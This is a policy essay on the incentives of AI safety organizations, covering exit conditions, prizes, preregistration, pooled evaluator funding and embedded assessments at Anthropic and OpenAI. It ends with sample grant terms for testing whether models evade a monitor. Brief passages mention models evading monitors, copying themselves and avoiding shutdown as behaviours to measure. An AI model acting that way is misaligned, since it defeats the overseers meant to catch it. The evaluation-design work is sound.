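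Some donors set a closing date. Atlantic Philanthropies decided in 2002 to spend everything, gave away about $8 billion in total and closed in 2020. The Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045. Staff at such a foundation can't keep their jobs by keeping a problem alive, since the jobs will end anyway. Most of the evidence that a closing date improves grant-making comes from people who were involved. One drawback is that the leaders of a foundation near its end want a success to show for its money. Another is that grantees may lose their funding while the problem is still there, as malaria programmes did in the 1960s. Donors who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years have a good reason to spend quickly, but they should consider what happens to the field if they are wrong about the date.

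A funder can write an exit condition into a grant, so that funding ends once the organization achieves a stated goal. Suppose the grant pays $2 million a year for three years and the organization meets the condition after two. If the funder stops paying, the organization loses $2 million by succeeding. Letting it keep half of that money for severance or new work would reduce the loss to $1 million.

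Unfortunately, the same payment rewards a false claim of success. Suppose that a successful claim brings a bonus *B*, that outsiders expose a false one with probability *d*, and that exposure costs the organization *L* in future grants. A false claim pays if

(1 − *d*)*B* > *dL*, which means *d* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If an organization could gain a $1 million bonus and has $3 million to lose, a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter it from claiming a false result. Deterring a new group with only $500,000 to lose would take a 67% chance. The funder should therefore withhold the bonus until a second team has repeated the result, especially if the organization has little reputation to lose.

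### Rewards for finishing

An advance market commitment goes further, because the funder pays nothing until somebody supplies the product. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and kills many young children. Participating companies agreed to sell to poor countries for at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund roughly doubled what they were paid for about the first fifth of the doses. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed in 2010.

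The effect is still in dispute. Michael Kremer, an economist who had helped devise the scheme, wrote with two colleagues in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine. They found that its use in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières answered that both companies had largely developed their vaccines before they signed, so the donors had overpaid for existing products. A comparison with one other vaccine is also weak evidence, especially since rotavirus vaccines had supply problems of their own. The scheme probably got companies to build factories sooner, but it provides little evidence about whether such a promise can lead to a discovery.

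For AI, a promise to buy would work best for something a buyer can specify, such as a test that predicts which models will evade a monitor. It would not work for "safe AI", because nobody could tell when to pay. Prizes have the same limitation. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, offered up to $50,000 for a way to get an AI model to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, none of which solved the problem. The centre's own researchers judged the entries, mostly by looking for cases where a proposal would fail. A prize like this can attract new people, but the judges are still people whose work depends on the problem.

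A prize can also reward alarming results. The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and 11 tasks won small awards. Google researchers then tried the same tasks on models trained with much more computing power and found that only four still showed this pattern. The entrants' results were real, but the organizers had asked only for cases where larger models did worse. To prevent this kind of incentive, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators get no extra pay for finding more failures and none that depends on a favourable result.

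People lose less by finishing their work if they have a guaranteed next job, as many smallpox workers did. A government AI institute could borrow staff from universities and other departments. A foundation could promise a year's salary to the policy specialists of any charity that closes after meeting its exit condition. For four specialists at $150,000 each, this would cost $600,000, which is little compared with several more years of grants. But nobody has tested the idea directly, and people with comfortable jobs waiting may not resist hard enough if their organization is closing too early. The guarantee should never come from an AI company, because evaluators would then have a reason to please their future employer.

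### Measuring a danger apart from reducing it

Taiwan tried separating diagnosis from treatment. Its doctors used to sell the drugs they prescribed, but from 1997 the government required many clinics to leave dispensing to pharmacists. A study by Yiing-Jenq Chou and colleagues found that clinics without their own pharmacist prescribed less often, and that drug spending per visit there was 12% to 36% lower than in areas without the reform. But clinics could also comply by employing a pharmacist, and those that did kept the income from drug sales and went on prescribing as before. Total health spending didn't fall.

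For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. At least one of the four embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November would have difficulty with such a rule. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and OpenAI's own researchers are to use its findings to improve them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very valuable, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as independent assessment. Another of the four, Apollo Research, offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it could gain customers by reporting that models misbehave.

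Separating the organizations that measure AI risks from those that sell remedies loses some expertise and removes only the incentive that comes from those sales, because an organization that only measures risks still needs people to doubt that AI is safe.

### Committing to a test before seeing the result

Preregistration means writing down the question, the method and the threshold before a test begins. It gives researchers less freedom to pick the result they like, whether alarming or reassuring. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, and in 2 of the 25 published after. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

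Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before each test, explain any later changes, and separate planned findings from exploratory ones. Evaluators could still report unexpected findings, and readers would know to treat them with more caution.

A threshold also makes disagreements more precise. Without Anthropic's written early-warning threshold, METR's doubts about the July models would have been a vague complaint about tone.

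A threshold doesn't work if nobody knows how to measure what it limits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what those methods are. It points out that engineers can usually list the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings. Cotra adds that a company's training may only teach models to do well on tests of good behaviour. For now, preregistering narrow tests makes more sense than preregistering a single limit on total risk.

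The threshold for government intervention also matters. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government intervene only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold would constrain a company little, because evaluators could rarely prove that it had been crossed.

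### Null results and work with opponents

Publishing every result counters selective publication, which can make even an honest organization's record misleading. Erick Turner and colleagues measured this selection in a 2008 study of 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

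A legal duty to publish isn't enough. American law requires many trials to report results within a year, but in 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% had done so on time, and no one had ever been fined. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme did much better by holding back part of each grant until it received a full report, which it then published in its own journal. About 98% of its later projects were published. An AI funder could copy this cheaply. It should also require each null result to state how large an effect the test could have missed, because it is easy to reassure people with a tiny trial that finds no danger.

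In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but the answer to one of the best was expected to narrow it by only about one percentage point. The most useful questions included whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

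That result is disappointing for anyone hoping for agreement, but the method is useful mainly because sceptics and worried researchers who choose a test together can't easily dismiss a result that goes against their views. It works better for narrow questions, such as whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, than for the chance of extinction. It also needs opponents who care about the answer, because a critic who is paid to object has no reason to agree on a fair test.

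### Who pays and who chooses

The best evidence for changing how evaluators get their work is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, each top company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move to another company after a set period.

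Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund because companies could stop paying into a voluntary one. In their design, evaluators bid for work by submitting test plans, and an allocation committee compares costs only among bids that are good enough. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed stages and never sees the findings. Some money is set aside for other teams to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block that.

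Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding records. This is sensible, but an evaluator could use that finding to keep a problem open for years. They partly address this risk by requiring the evaluator to support the finding and by having an oversight body check the evaluator's work.

The precedents they cite are weaker than they look. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, pays its inspectors with compulsory fees from public companies, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people post, draws its money from a trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust protects the board from a sudden cut after an unwelcome decision, but the board still needs Meta to top it up.

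Politics is another obstacle. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a plan to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities. Congress replaced this with a study in the final law, and regulators never adopted the plan. Among the AI laws Kalkar and colleagues list, Illinois's goes furthest. From 2028 it will require large developers to have yearly audits by financially independent auditors, but it doesn't specify who approves the auditors. California's scheme is voluntary for developers.

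*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping private auditors but limiting a company's ability to shop around for a friendly one. It recommends standard contract terms, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies might accept this more readily than having evaluators assigned to them, but an auditor that depends on a client for future work would still have a reason to please that client.

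These proposals come largely from people whose organizations would get the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the compulsory-fund plan has two from Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI. They have an ordinary incentive to sustain the problem, since a law requiring evaluations forever would give evaluators a permanent market. Legislators could reduce this incentive by putting a review date in the law and letting low-risk systems leave the scheme.

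### The terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Access needs separate rules, because neither pooled fees nor assignment would help an evaluator whom a company shuts out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders get about the same access to systems, staff and private information as employees who do similar work.

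Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in the company's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. For the assessment METR published in November, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

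In that report, METR described Anthropic's rights more broadly, as covering any non-public information. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October, so METR's next report will be a better test of whether the categories limit anything.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to remove private information from the report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The ban on publishing those results is the most serious restriction, because companies often use their newest and most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

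Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Few employees are likely to start such a conversation after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

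Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the four organizations good choices, but he thinks it falls short of that promise.

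OpenAI's terms have some strengths. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see what the public can't. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists waiting periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Anthropic could adopt all of this without revealing any secrets.

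Deeper access may leave the public with less evidence to check. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. By November it had seen far more of one company, which then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator can partly compensate by publishing each version of its work. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed.

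Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic for its November assessment, as Bot Mutiny reported. But both companies chose their evaluators and can decline to invite them again. In the earlier calculation, a 5% risk of losing access meant that a harsh report carried a loss equivalent to half a year of an evaluator's work. If a contract guaranteed several years of access and only a third party could end it, the risk might fall to 1% and the loss to about five weeks. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence, and a good test of that proposal would be whether it includes such a guarantee.

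### Matching the remedy to the organization

The table below lists remedies that seem to suit each kind of organization. They are based on each kind's incentives and the evidence above, because nobody has yet tested most of them on AI safety organizations.

| Organization | Remedies that suit it | How they could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | Thresholds written before the tests; reports that go straight to the board; the right to talk to outside evaluators | Managers set thresholds that a model can hardly cross |
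| Government institute | A review every six years by an outsider; staff on loan from other departments | Warnings get louder before the review, or the institute lapses by accident |
| Independent evaluator | Pooled fees; assignment by a third party; guaranteed access; plans recorded in advance | The evaluator returns "insufficient evidence" every time |
| Research nonprofit | Part of the grant held back until every result is out; tests designed with critics | Small studies that find nothing reassure people too much |
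| Advocacy nonprofit | Exit conditions with a completion payment; a year's salary for specialists who lose their jobs | The group claims victory too early |
| Grant-maker | A fixed life, or outside panels for large renewals; fewer AI shares | Staff want a success before the money runs out |

### Sample terms for an evaluator

These terms would suit a three-year grant of $6 million to a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can act against instructions without a monitor noticing. Term 8 sets the number of attempts at 300 because a model that evades the monitor in 1% of attempts would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never succeeding in that many. If no attempt succeeds, that suggests the true rate is below 1%, at least for the kinds of attempt the testers thought of.

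1. **Money.** The funder pays $2 million a year from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2030. Pay never depends on what the evaluator finds.
2. **Plans.** Before each test, the evaluator files a dated plan with an outside registry. The plan names the results that would raise or lower its concern.
3. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes every completed test within 90 days, with the size of effect it could have missed. It may take another 90 days if the details would help attackers. The funder holds back 10% of each year's money until the results are out.
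4. **Access.** The evaluator accepts no contract that lets a company veto a finding or end access because of one. It reports what it asked for, what the company refused and how redactions affected its conclusions.
5. **Lost access.** If a company withdraws access after a critical report, the funder keeps paying for at least 12 months.
6. **Conflicts.** Nobody assesses a company in which they hold shares, which they left in the past two years or with which they are discussing a job. The evaluator sells no repairs or advice to companies it tests.
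7. **First exit condition.** The evaluator retires any test that the newest models from three developers all pass at least 95% of the time in two successive rounds.
8. **Second exit condition.** It halves the programme if, in two yearly rounds in a row, 300 attempts on the newest model from each of three developers produce no unnoticed success. Outside critics and specialists in attacking AI systems each design a third of the attempts.
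9. **Third exit condition.** It hands a test over once two other bodies have repeated the results without its help.
10. **Reopening.** It restarts halved work if a later model succeeds unnoticed even once in a yearly check of 100 attempts.
11. **Completion payment.** After an exit condition cuts the programme's cost, the evaluator keeps half of the money saved, once a second team has confirmed the result. The rest goes back to the funder.
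12. **Reviews.** On 31 January 2028 the funder compares the filed plans with the published results. On 31 July 2029 a panel of one supporter, one critic and a chair acceptable to both decides whether any exit condition has been met and recommends renewal, reduction or closure, six months before the money ends.
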